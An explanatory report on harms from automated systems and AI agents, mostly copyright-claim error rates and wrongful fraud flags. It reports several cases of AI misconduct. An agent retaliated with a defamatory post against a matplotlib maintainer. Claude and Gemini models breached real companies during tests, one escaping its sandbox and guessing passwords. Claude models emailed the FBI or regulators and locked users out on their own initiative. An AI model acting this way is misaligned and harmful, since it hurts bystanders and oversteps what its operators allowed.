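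In these cases, the named person with the worst outcome was Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026 he made a routine decision to reject a code change from an agent called MJ Rathbun, citing a requirement that contributions come from people. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) records that the agent researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias and "gatekeeping". Shambaugh disputed some of the post's claims.

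He investigated the agent in a series of posts on The Shamblog titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. He found from GitHub's activity records that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. No person could have kept up that pace alone, but someone could have sent the agent an instruction during that time.

The operator came forward anonymously several days later. In an account reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator described the project as a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs, submit the fixes and blog frequently about its work, and had then mostly sent it replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the usual answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator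 denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on the negative reactions, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional".

The agent also worked from a file that described its personality. The file included the phrase "scientific programming God" as a description of the agent and the instructions "Don't stand down" and "Don't be an asshole", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. Shambaugh therefore considers it possible that the operator set the agent up to be combative, or that the agent drifted that way through its own edits. In either case, the operator had enabled the agent to publish without review and then gave little attention to what it published.

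Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. These personal estimates rest on clues such as the speed of the posts and the difference between the agent's writing style and the operator's. Shambaugh acknowledges that an anonymous operator could have invented the whole account. If the operator did order the attack, this was a case of abuse.

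Even if the agent acted alone, the case differs from a misdirected complaint because the agent attacked the person who had rejected its code. But Shambaugh had not chosen to deal with an agent. He maintained a public project, and the agent submitted code to it.

He spent hours that day writing a reply so that people who searched for his name would find his side of the story. He was better protected than most targets would be, because he knew that the author was an AI agent, so he did not have to fear a violent stranger, and he had already removed his personal information from data brokers' sites. Even so, roughly a quarter of commenters on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

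A second error followed when the technology site Ars Technica covered the attack and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh sees this as accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to protect. He had no similar way to hold the agent's operator accountable, because he did not know the operator's name.

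The operator's apology was conditional: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the agent's account then became inactive. Shambaugh calls the post defamation, which has its own legal tests.

### Reports that someone has to read

Maintainers also lose time to submissions that are not hostile. The volunteers behind curl, a free program for transferring data over networks, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, complained repeatedly about AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

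People generally submitted these reports themselves, using text from a chatbot, and many presumably hoped to be paid. The case is therefore better evidence of how much work AI-written messages create for their recipients than of how agents behave on their own. A security team cannot safely ignore a report, because it may describe a real flaw. Before rejecting it, a developer has to find the code it refers to and check that the described attack would not work, which is slow when the report is fluent and technically plausible.

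The burden depends heavily on the share of reports that are genuine. Suppose, for illustration, that a team of volunteers needs two hours to check each report. If one in five is genuine, the team works ten hours for every real flaw it finds. If more bad reports arrive and only one in twenty is genuine, each real flaw takes 40 hours. The extra 30 hours would come out of the volunteers' work on the program itself.

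With chatbots, writing a report took almost no effort, so even a slim chance of payment made one worth sending. Curl responded by removing the reward, which also ended payments to researchers who find real flaws and had never sent a bad report.

### Strangers who call the wrong number

A chatbot that sends no messages itself can still cause someone to contact a stranger, by giving out a private person's phone number as that of a business. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), a report for the newspaper El País, describes one such case. In August 2026 an angry woman wrote on WhatsApp to Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who withheld his surname, to demand a refund from an online pharmacy. When he explained that he was a private individual, she apologised and sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's.

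Other people contacted him about a used mountain bike, a delivery of mangoes and a car that needed cleaning. He received at least eight calls or messages between August and October. Where he could find out how people had got his number, it had usually come from Gemini Flash. In one case, ChatGPT had given it to a Russian man looking for work as a cook.

Eight contacts in three months are a nuisance, though Fernando worried that they were becoming more frequent. He could not know how many people had received his number, since he heard only from those who used it. At least one of the people who contacted him may have been harmed more than he was. A woman who wanted to ask a clinic about a gynaecological treatment sent him her name, her photograph and details of her health.

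Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* (2026) reports that experts disagreed about why the chatbots kept giving out the same number. Fernando, who has had the number since 2021, suspects that a company used it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks it may have appeared on commercial web pages that became part of the models' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist, suggested that the number may have had no commercial source. Language models do not produce digits entirely at random, so some combinations may come up repeatedly. Google also said the error might be a hallucination, its term for something that a model makes up.

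How to stop the calls depends on why the models give out the number. If it came from an old business listing, someone could correct the listing, although models that had already learned the number might keep giving it out. There is no listing to correct if the models generate the number themselves. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which fits Hernández-Orallo's explanation but does not rule out a page that has since disappeared.

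Before Fernando's case, in June 2025, Meta's assistant on WhatsApp gave out a private individual's phone number when a user asked how to contact a train company. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) classes this as an incident because the disclosure itself breached the person's privacy. In May 2026 MIT Technology Review published an article by Eileen Guo on chatbots that give out real people's phone numbers. The article covered research by Yael Eiger and two collaborators on how chatbots can be used to find people's personal information, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

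In these cases, the caller was a person who could be told about the mistake. The woman who wanted a refund stopped as soon as Fernando explained. An agent pursuing the same refund might treat his denial as an evasive answer from the pharmacy and write again, especially if its operator had told it not to give up.

### Tests that reached real companies

The most serious known intrusions of 2026 happened during AI companies' own tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. *Google's Gemini went rogue and breached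 three companies* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that Gemini also escaped a restricted environment, guessed passwords and breached three companies, and that Google at first kept quiet about it. The developers were running these agents themselves and knew the technology far better than a small shop owner would, but the intrusions still reached organisations that the exercises were never meant to involve.

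## How often do automated copyright notices hit the wrong target?

Copyright complaints are much better documented than agents' emails. Researchers and companies have counted them for years, and some recipients publish the notices they get, so outsiders can check them. The figures range from well under 1% of complaints overturned to 86% rejected, mainly because they measure different things. Many of the complaints counted harmed no bystander.

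### A hand-checked sample from 2013

The most careful audit of takedown notices is now old. Urban and colleagues checked notices from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive to which some companies send copies of the complaints they receive. The 288,675 notices contained 108,331,663 requests, each typically about one web address. The researchers and a team of law students took a random sample of 1,826 requests and compared the work the sender wanted to protect with the material at the address. As far as they could tell, software had generated every request in the sample.

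In 4.2% of the requests, the material was clearly not the work named. Many of these errors came from loose keyword searches. A complaint about the singer Usher listed a film called *The House of Usher*, and one about the HBO series *Girls* listed an episode of *New Girl*. A firm acting for Microsoft complained about the 397th page of some search results, which included an episode of *Extreme Makeover: Home Edition*. Other errors are hard to explain, such as a complaint about HBO's *Newsroom* that pointed to a Dutch e-book.

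Across the whole archive, 4.2% comes to about 4.5 million requests in six months. Urban and colleagues give a range of 2 to 7 million, based on a margin of error of 2.29 percentage points. That margin suits a share near 50%. For a share *p* in a sample of *n* requests, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √[*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*]

which is about 0.9 points here, so the range narrows to roughly 3.6 to 5.5 million.

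The larger uncertainty comes from the 26% of cases in which the material had disappeared before the reviewers looked. They assumed these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. If all the mismatches they found came from the other 74%, the error rate among requests they could check was about 5.7%. Google, which received nearly all the notices, also withheld duplicates and some of the complaints it had rejected.

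A much larger share of the requests, 28.4%, had at least one feature that cast doubt on their validity. The most common problem, affecting 15.4%, was that the notice did not meet the legal requirements, usually because it was unclear which work or material the sender meant. Another 7.3% targeted material that might qualify as fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. This material was mostly remixes, mashups and cover versions. Determining how many of the doubtful requests were wrong would require a closer look at each case.

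News reports nonetheless applied the figure to takedown requests in general. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objected that the sample consisted mostly of complaints to Google. The objection to the news reports is fair, and Urban and colleagues had stated the limitation themselves: 99.8% of the requests in the archive concerned Google's web search. Google helped fund the work, but the researchers report that it had no say in the methods and did not review the results before publication.

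Even the 4.2% overstates the harm to bystanders. More than two-thirds of the sampled requests concerned torrent and file-search sites, while personal websites, blogs, social media and news sites together made up less than 1%. One complaint about the Paramount film *An Officer and a Gentleman* pointed to a copy of *Anchorman*, another Paramount film. The notice was false, but Paramount might well have wanted that copy removed too.

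Complaints that people sent themselves were doubtful more often than automated ones. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70.2% were doubtful. One person had sent more than half of the sample, but the figure was still 36.8% without that person's requests. Joe Karaganis, one of the researchers, told TorrentFreak that the problem with automation was its scale, which had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible (*28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*).

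In an earlier study, Urban and another researcher examined 876 notices from 2002 to 2005, when people still wrote most of them, and found serious questions about the underlying copyright claim in 31%. The two studies used somewhat different criteria, but automation does not seem to have made the typical complaint much worse. It did allow senders to go from hundreds of notices in a few years to more than 100 million requests in six months.

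### When a trusted sender makes mistakes

About 95% of the requests in the 2013 audit came from members of Google's Trusted Copyright Removal Program, which lets companies with a record of accurate complaints submit thousands of web addresses a day. That record is reassuring only if the company's software still works as it did when the company earned the record.

Topple Track, a service run by the music company Symphonic Distribution, belonged to the program in 2018. That August, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, found that Topple Track had asked Google to delist an EFF page about a court case for infringing a song that was not on the page. Topple Track had made similar complaints about other unrelated sites. Symphonic apologised and blamed bugs that had caused its system to target sites on its whitelist. Google expelled Topple Track from the program.

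Some senders in the 2013 audit did not keep their lists of targets current. One enforcement firm, MarkMonitor/DtecNet, sent 57,555 requests about four file-sharing sites long after the sites had closed, so the requests probably harmed nobody.

### Complaints about pages with nothing on them

More recently, Automattic, the company behind the blogging service WordPress.com, counted 838 unusable reports from one company, Enforcity, between July and December 2025 (*Transparency Report Update*, 2026). Automattic describes Enforcity's notices as AI-generated complaints about content that did not exist.

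Enforcity sells AI-driven copyright protection from $29 a month, mainly to people who publish on OnlyFans, a subscription site best known for adult material. Steve Blythe, Automattic's head of policy and process, said that some of Enforcity's notices listed pages with no content. Others listed addresses that searched a WordPress site for keywords the sender had filled in and found nothing. Software can generate any number of such addresses, because a site will usually return a results page for any search terms.

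Automattic first contacted Enforcity about the problem in September 2025 but was still receiving hundreds of its notices in January 2026. The notices then stopped for at least some weeks. Enforcity replied publicly that it was working with Automattic and improving its "AI validation safeguards". It suggested that technical factors such as the structure of the web addresses might explain the unusable reports, and said it was checking whether someone had sent notices in its name without authorisation. It did not directly answer the charge that the content had never existed.

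These notices identified nothing to remove, so the burden fell on Automattic's staff, who review such complaints by hand. Automattic suspects that the senders are paid by the number of reports they file, valid or not. If so, the notices would be closer to abuse than to error. But Enforcity advertises a monthly subscription, so it would not obviously earn more from each extra notice. It might still gain from large totals, since it promotes its more than 350 million removals on its website.

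Automattic processed 2,431 takedown notices about WordPress.com in those six months, 20% more than a year earlier, and rejected 86% of them. Enforcity sent 838 of the notices, about a third. Even if Automattic rejected all of those, it still rejected about 79% of everyone else's. Without Enforcity's notices, the total would have fallen by about a fifth from the year before instead of rising.

High rejection rates at WordPress.com also predate AI-written notices. Only 27% of the 123,211 notices it has processed since 2014 led to any removal. But the sender of a rejected notice has not necessarily accused the wrong person. A photographer whose pictures really were stolen could have a notice rejected for leaving out a required statement, repeating an earlier complaint, or asking for the removal of something already gone.

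A high removal rate is equally weak evidence that a sender is accurate. Enforcity defended itself by noting that Google removes 95.6% of the addresses Enforcity reports. Urban and colleagues cite a similar figure, 97.5%, for Google's removals overall in the period before their audit, yet their reviewers had doubts about more than a quarter of the requests they examined. Enforcity's rate at Google therefore depends partly on how closely Google examines complaints, and a sender's rate could differ widely between companies even if its practices stayed the same.

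### YouTube's 2.5 billion claims

Most automated copyright claims on YouTube never become takedown notices. A company with access to Content ID, YouTube's matching system, supplies a recording and chooses in advance whether to block matching videos, collect their advertising revenue or only track them. Rights holders took the revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025, so a mistaken claim usually costs the uploader income but leaves the video online.

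TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports these figures from YouTube's latest transparency report:

| Content ID in 2025 | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 2,502,941,368 | |
| Claims that uploaders disputed | 12,840,608 | 0.51% of claims |
| Disputes resolved for the uploader | about 8.7 million | 67.42% of disputes |
| Cases that reached the last stage | 10,698 | 0.08% of disputes |

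If the claimant rejects a dispute, the uploader can appeal, and uploaders who appealed won 75% of the time. At the last stage, YouTube restores the video unless the rights holder sues. Fewer than 1% of those cases led to a lawsuit, or about a hundred at most.

About 0.35% of claims, or roughly one in 290, were overturned, based on multiplying the share of claims disputed by the share of disputes resolved for the uploader. The year before, YouTube handled 2.2 billion claims, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. TorrentFreak later reported that uploaders won 70% of their disputes that year.

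YouTube treats the low level of disputes as a good sign. But when an uploader wins a dispute, the claim was not necessarily wrong. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the claimant does not respond to the dispute within 30 days. A company might let a valid claim lapse because the video earned almost nothing. Uploaders may also have lost some disputes over bad claims, because a dispute counts in the claimant's favour if the claimant upholds its own claim.

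Uploaders also let some wrong claims stand. Let *w* be the share of all claims that uploaders get overturned, and *d* the share of wrong claims that they get overturned. If every overturned claim was wrong, then

share of claims that are wrong = *w* / *d*

In 2025, *w* was about 0.35%, but nobody knows *d*. The answer depends heavily on it:

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders get overturned | Implied share of claims that are wrong | Implied number of wrong claims in 2025 |
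|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 0.35% | 8.7 million |
| 50% | 0.7% | 17 million |
| 10% | 3.5% | 87 million |
| 1% | 35% | 866 million |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic, but there is good reason to think many people let wrong claims stand. EFF, writing about YouTube's figures for early 2021, argued that creators find the process confusing and fear losing their channels if they dispute a claim. That fear has some basis. According to Google's *Appeal a Content ID claim*, a claimant who rejects an appeal can file a formal removal request, and if the request is valid, the uploader loses the video and the channel gets a copyright strike.

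Many other uploaders may not care. Someone who posts a wedding video and earns nothing from it has little reason to spend time arguing over its advertising revenue.

In 2025, uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through YouTube's public web form, about 19 times the rate for Content ID claims. Part of the difference must come from the quality of the complaints, since anyone can use the form, while only 7,626 approved rights holders can use Content ID. But uploaders probably also object more often because they lose the video itself.

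YouTube's staff judged more than 6% of the removal requests made through the web form to be likely false claims of copyright ownership. Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, which covers late 2023, calls such requests "abusive". The figure is therefore mostly suspected fraud, such as a person claiming to own somebody else's video. It would leave out requests from real owners who reported the wrong video by mistake, so it is a poor estimate of how often notices hit the wrong target.

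### The right music and the wrong claim

An experiment can find errors that nobody disputes. Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026) uploaded music whose legal status they already knew and recorded how Content ID responded. The videos had blank screens and stayed private, so the public could not watch them. Their paper, *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, is a preliminary draft for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference.

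The first test used short excerpts from 4,000 commercial recordings under copyright. Content ID claimed 2,186 of them and identified the right work in 97.9% of those cases. The researchers think most of the other 1,814 went unclaimed because the recordings were missing from YouTube's database, or because their owners had no access to Content ID or chose not to use it.

For the second test, they uploaded 790 recordings of old classical music. The compositions were out of copyright, and the owners of the recordings had licensed them for reuse. YouTube's rules bar anyone from using Content ID to claim such recordings. Content ID nevertheless flagged 359 of the videos, or 45.4%.

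Content ID identified the right composition in 92.6% of the 417 claims on these videos. But where it matched a video to a particular recording, it chose the wrong one. It might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by someone else. Two good performances of the same piece sound alike, so a pianist who records Bach can lose advertising revenue to a label that owns another pianist's version.

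Other errors came from the ownership information, which YouTube relies on rights holders to enter. YouTube does not ask them when a copyright expires. One claimant, LatinAutorPerf, appeared in 81 of the 417 claims. Its entries, or those of its affiliates, credited a piece by Joseph Haydn, who died in 1809, to Béla Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with "copyfraud", false claims to own works that anyone may use for free. Carelessness could produce similar entries, though, and the uploader would lose the same revenue either way.

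The third test examined whether claims reflected differences in copyright between countries. The researchers used 630 compositions that were still under copyright in the European Union, some of which had lost protection in the United States. For example, Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is free to use in the United States, while his Fifth is not. Of the claims on works that were free to use in the United States, 49% applied there anyway, compared with 62% of the claims on works still protected there. When the researchers compared works by the same composer, the gap shrank to less than 10 percentage points. They infer that rights holders often specify countries for a whole catalogue without checking each work.

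These results explain how a company can truthfully advertise a very accurate matching system that still makes many unjustified claims. Recognising a melody doesn't establish who owns it, in which country and until when. An AI agent that identified copied photographs perfectly could make the same kind of mistake if its operator gave it an outdated list of licences.

The 45.4% is the share of innocent uploads that Content ID flagged, not the share of its claims that are wrong. The earlier base-rate calculation shows how different those two figures can be. The test used old classical music because any claim on it would be a mistake. This made the test unusually hard, since performers record the same pieces again and again.

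In the first test, 2.1% of claims named the wrong work, which may be a more typical rate. At that rate, about 53 million claims in 2025 would have named the wrong work, six times as many as uploaders got overturned. Some of those apparent errors may only reflect mislabelled database entries. Many of the uploaders would also have had little to complain about, because they had used protected music without permission, even if the claim named the wrong song.

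### One complaint and 8,100 repositories

A complaint can also affect many more people than the sender listed. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the program's private source code. Copies spread on GitHub. Anthropic sent a takedown notice that named one repository (a project's collection of files) and about 96 forks, which are users' own editable copies of a project. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

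Some of the affected repositories had nothing to do with the leak. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that several developers had only forked Anthropic's official Claude Code repository, which the company itself had made public. One fork, belonging to a developer known as Theo, contained only a small edit he had proposed. Another, belonging to Daniel San, contained skills, examples and documentation.

GitHub normally protects people in this position. It announced in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) that copyright owners would have to investigate and name each fork, because forks can differ considerably from the original. But under its current guide, GitHub may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the sender states under oath that they have reviewed a representative number of forks and believe that all or most of them infringe to the same extent as the original. Anthropic claimed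 in its notice that most of the forks infringed to that extent.

The exception saves much work when thousands of people copy the same stolen file, but by design it allows some wrongful removals. The sender's statement about "most" of the 8,100 repositories would be true even if only 4,051 infringed, and about 4,000 innocent people could still lose access to their work. The number of disabled repositories that lacked the leaked code is unknown.

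When a complaint concerns only part of a repository, GitHub gives the owner about one business day to remove the disputed files. It skips this step when the sender alleges that the entire repository infringes, as Anthropic did, so developers whose forks contained only documentation could lose access to them before they could explain.

Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the removals to the forks it had listed. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said the wider removal was unintentional, and that Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar blamed "a communication mistake". APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that the company narrowed the request to one repository and 96 forks.

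Nobody has shown that an AI system wrote the notice or chose its targets, so the case is not evidence of an AI agent's error. Anthropic's lawyer made the claim about the forks, and GitHub removed thousands of them under its rule. But an agent could include the same statement in every complaint it filed, without reviewing any forks. The developers affected were also lucky that Anthropic is a prominent company, that its critics were loud, and that it corrected the mistake within days.

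### The rights holders' case for automation

Rights holders argue that they cannot keep up with piracy by hand. By late 2015, Google's web search was receiving about 17 million removal requests a week, according to Urban and colleagues. Spending one minute checking each request would take more than 7,000 people working full time. An independent musician could not pay for much of that work, and a pirate can upload a file again minutes after its removal.

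Automation also leaves many owners with too little protection. In the first test by Arnórsson and colleagues, Content ID claimed about 90% of recordings from major labels but only 58% of equally popular ones from independent labels. A stricter system would make fewer false claims but could miss more real copies, which could hurt small labels most.

Rights holders can also point out that more than 99% of Content ID claims go unchallenged, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because uploaders have several reasons to let a wrong claim stand. The 2013 audit supports rights holders better, since its reviewers found no obvious mismatch in about 96% of requests and most of the targets were the kinds of sites people use to share pirated files. When large senders target only such sites, even their mistakes seldom affect uninvolved people.

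The volume of notices is a much less convincing excuse for the simplest errors, which can be caught without 7,000 reviewers. Before sending a complaint, software could check for a blank page, a file-sharing site that closed a year ago or a composer who, like Haydn, has been dead for two centuries.

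## What happens when an automated system accuses the wrong person of fraud or crime?

The target of a mistaken copyright claim usually loses a web page or some advertising revenue. An accusation of fraud or crime goes to people who can refuse a loan, stop a benefit or open an investigation, and they often act before the accused knows of the accusation.

### A shared name

TransUnion, a US credit bureau, keeps records of people's borrowing and sells reports on them to lenders. It offered an extra check against the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other people American businesses may not deal with. The law firm Severson notes in its summary of the resulting lawsuit that TransUnion compared only first and last names. If a Joe Smith was on the list, the company flagged the credit report of every Joe Smith, according to *Grokking the Supreme Court's TransUnion Decision*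 (2021), on Eric Goldman's blog.

Sergio Ramirez shared a name with someone on the Treasury's list. A car dealer refused to sell him a car because, the salesperson said, he was "on a terrorist list". Class Defense Blog (2021) reports that he had trouble getting a car loan, was embarrassed in front of his family and cancelled a holiday. He had nothing to do with the people the Treasury was pursuing, and checking his date of birth would probably have shown this.

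He sued on behalf of 8,185 people whose files carried such an alert. According to Midpage, a legal research service, TransUnion had sent out reports on 1,853 of them during the seven months the case covered. The other 6,332 alerts had stayed in the company's files. A jury awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages, which do not require proof of a particular loss, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court cut the total from just over $60 million to about $40 million.

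In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the group could not sue over the alerts. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021) explains that federal courts hear claims for damages only from people who have suffered a concrete injury, and a risk of harm that never materialises does not count. The majority compared the alerts to defamation, which requires that someone other than the victim receive the false statement. The 1,853 people whose reports had gone to lenders could therefore sue, but the rest could not because nobody outside TransUnion had seen their alerts.

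The distinction makes sense for people whose alerts were never sent out, but whether an alert was sent depended largely on whether the person happened to apply for credit in those seven months. About 23% of the group had their reports sent out in that time. If everyone had the same 23% chance in each further seven months, and TransUnion left the alerts in place, lenders would have received reports on nearly 60% of the group within two years, with no change to the error in the files.

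### Michigan's fraud software

Public benefit systems accuse a different group, people who claim money from the agency, but many of those accused have done nothing wrong.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. According to workers who later sued in the federal case *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with other records, such as employers' wage reports, and treated a mismatch as a sign of fraud. It then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using. If the person didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud.

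Some mismatches came from the system's arithmetic. Suppose a warehouse worker earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the remaining seven. The employer reports only the quarterly total. If the software spreads that total evenly over 13 weeks, the worker appears to have earned $500 a week, even in the seven weeks for which the worker truthfully reported no income.

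After a finding of fraud, Michigan demanded repayment of the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that charging the penalties automatically had made matters worse. An earlier Bridge Michigan article described a woman who had declared bankruptcy and an electrician whose wife cried before Christmas after the state demanded $13,000.

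Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the State of Michigan, the computer had made 40,195 of these findings without human involvement, and reviewers reversed 85% of them, or about 34,000. Staff had investigated the other 22,589 after the computer flagged them. Robert Charette reported in IEEE Spectrum that reviewers reversed 44% of those, so human involvement roughly halved the error rate but left it very high. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* gave a widely repeated figure of 93% for the computer-only findings, but it was published while the review was still under way, and the 85% figure covers more cases.

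The review also gives a rare measurement of how many wrongly accused people never appeal. Only 4,955 of the fraud findings from the period, about 7%, had gone through the appeals process, so an agency that judged MiDAS by its appeals would have missed most of its errors. YouTube's low dispute rate doesn't show how many wrong copyright claims go uncontested, but the Michigan review found tens of thousands of wrong fraud findings that were never appealed. Most of the wrongly accused did not appeal even though they had lost money and faced a fraud penalty.

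In October 2022, the State of Michigan (2022) announced a $20 million settlement of a state class action over false accusations that led to the seizure of people's property without due process. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the period under review. The University of Michigan (2024) puts the number of plaintiffs at about 3,000, far fewer than the number of people falsely found to have committed fraud. The settlement averages less than $7,000 per plaintiff before legal fees.

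### Families who had not left the country

The UK's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025, with much more human involvement. HMRC pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it asked the Home Office to check its claimants against airline travel records and identify anyone who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more.

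Those records were not meant to be conclusive. They come mainly from information passengers give before they travel, so they include people who booked a flight but did not board it. They also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. HMRC knew about these weaknesses, so in a 2024 pilot, experienced staff looked for signs that a flagged claimant still had a job in the UK and removed about one match in eight before contacting anyone.

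The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what changed when HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025. Experienced staff were not available, so HMRC used temporary workers. It decided that the employment check was too difficult for them and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office search also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. Staff suspended payments to 23,794 claimants when they wrote to ask for evidence. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent claimants a 14-page form with 73 questions.

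In one of the affected families, a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*. Families in Northern Ireland were the worst affected, because people there often fly home through Dublin and cross the land border. HMRC found that 744 of the 826 claimants it had investigated there, or 90%, were entitled to their money.

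HMRC's chief executive gave Parliament the latest count in September (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had confirmed that about 14,400 of the families were eligible and about 9,300 were not, with about 100 cases still open. Roughly 60% of the suspensions affected families who were entitled to the benefit. In January, HMRC had put the share at 71% or more. It later found that it had underestimated how many suspensions were correct, and ineligible cases had taken longer to close.

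Even the latest count could be too high or too low. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible, and claimants in the pilot later overturned about 14% of its findings against them. But once the problems became public, HMRC let people confirm by telephone, without documents, that they lived in the UK, so some who had left may have kept their benefit.

HMRC could have avoided much of the damage by checking employment records before it stopped anyone's payments. When staff finally ran a simplified employment check in October and November, it cleared 5,327 claimants, more than a third of those wrongly suspended.

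HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, following guidance, suspended payments by hand and that software made none of these decisions. The case is therefore not an example of an autonomous agent's error, but it shows that a human decision gives people little protection when the person making it has no better evidence than the computer match.

### Reports to the police

Technology companies also use software to find and report child sexual abuse material. They can detect known images by matching digital fingerprints, as copyright systems do, and a match is strong evidence. To detect new images, they need a model that classifies what a picture shows, and an innocent photograph can resemble a criminal one.

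In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on a San Francisco father whom she called Mark. His toddler had a painful genital infection in 2021, and a nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation. Mark's phone copied them to his Google account, where Google's software flagged them. Google disabled the account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his searches, messages and photographs. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach Mark to tell him, because Google had also cut off his email and phone number. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

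The software correctly recognised that the images showed a naked child, but it lacked the medical context, which was in the messages between the parents and the clinic. A reviewer who saw only the photographs would have lacked that context too.

More recent figures cover far more reports, but in less detail. American companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes many of them to police abroad. Germany's federal police (BKA) received 205,728 of these tips in 2024 and classed 106,353, just over half, as relevant under German criminal law (BKA, 2025). Its head, Holger Münch, said it had ultimately forwarded about 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*.

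Neither number is an error rate. A picture that is lawful in Germany may be illegal in the United States, and a tip can describe a real crime without enough information to identify anyone. The figure of 16,000 also doesn't mean that only 8% of tips were useful, because one case may combine several tips. But about 99,000 tips described nothing that German police could pursue as a crime, and at least some of those presumably concerned people like Mark.

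Police in the United States have complained as well. At a trial in March 2026, New Mexico officials described many of the tips they received from Meta as "trash". Hughes and Dinzeo (2026), in *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*, report that Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, blamed federal reporting law for the excess. The law does give companies a reason to report doubtful cases, because a provider that knowingly fails to report apparent abuse material risks a heavy fine, while the law largely protects one that reports in good faith. This can explain why even a company with accurate software would send many weak reports.

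### Agents that decide to report someone

Google designed its software to look for abuse material, and Michigan bought MiDAS partly to find fraud. But an AI agent with an email account can accuse someone even if nobody asked it to look for wrongdoing.

Andon Labs, which later ran the Stockholm café, reported an early example in February 2025. Its *Vending-Bench* is a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine business over many months and pays a $2 daily fee. In one run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent someone to restock the machine before the goods had arrived. When that failed, the model declared the business closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so the daily fee continued. The model then wrote to the FBI to report the charges as a cybercrime.

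Nobody received the email because the business was simulated, but each step of the mistake could occur in a real one. The agent misjudged a delivery date, took an action that had no effect, and then interpreted an ordinary bill assuming the action had worked. An agent that did the same in a real business would have accused whoever collected the fee.

Anthropic described more deliberate reporting in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety document it published with the model in May 2025. In its tests, the model worked inside simulated organisations and came across evidence of serious wrongdoing. When it also had tools such as email and was told to take initiative or act boldly, it often took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and writing to the police or the press. In one example, the model found signs that a drug company had falsified clinical trial data and emailed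 the Food and Drug Administration. Earlier models had done similar things, but less readily.

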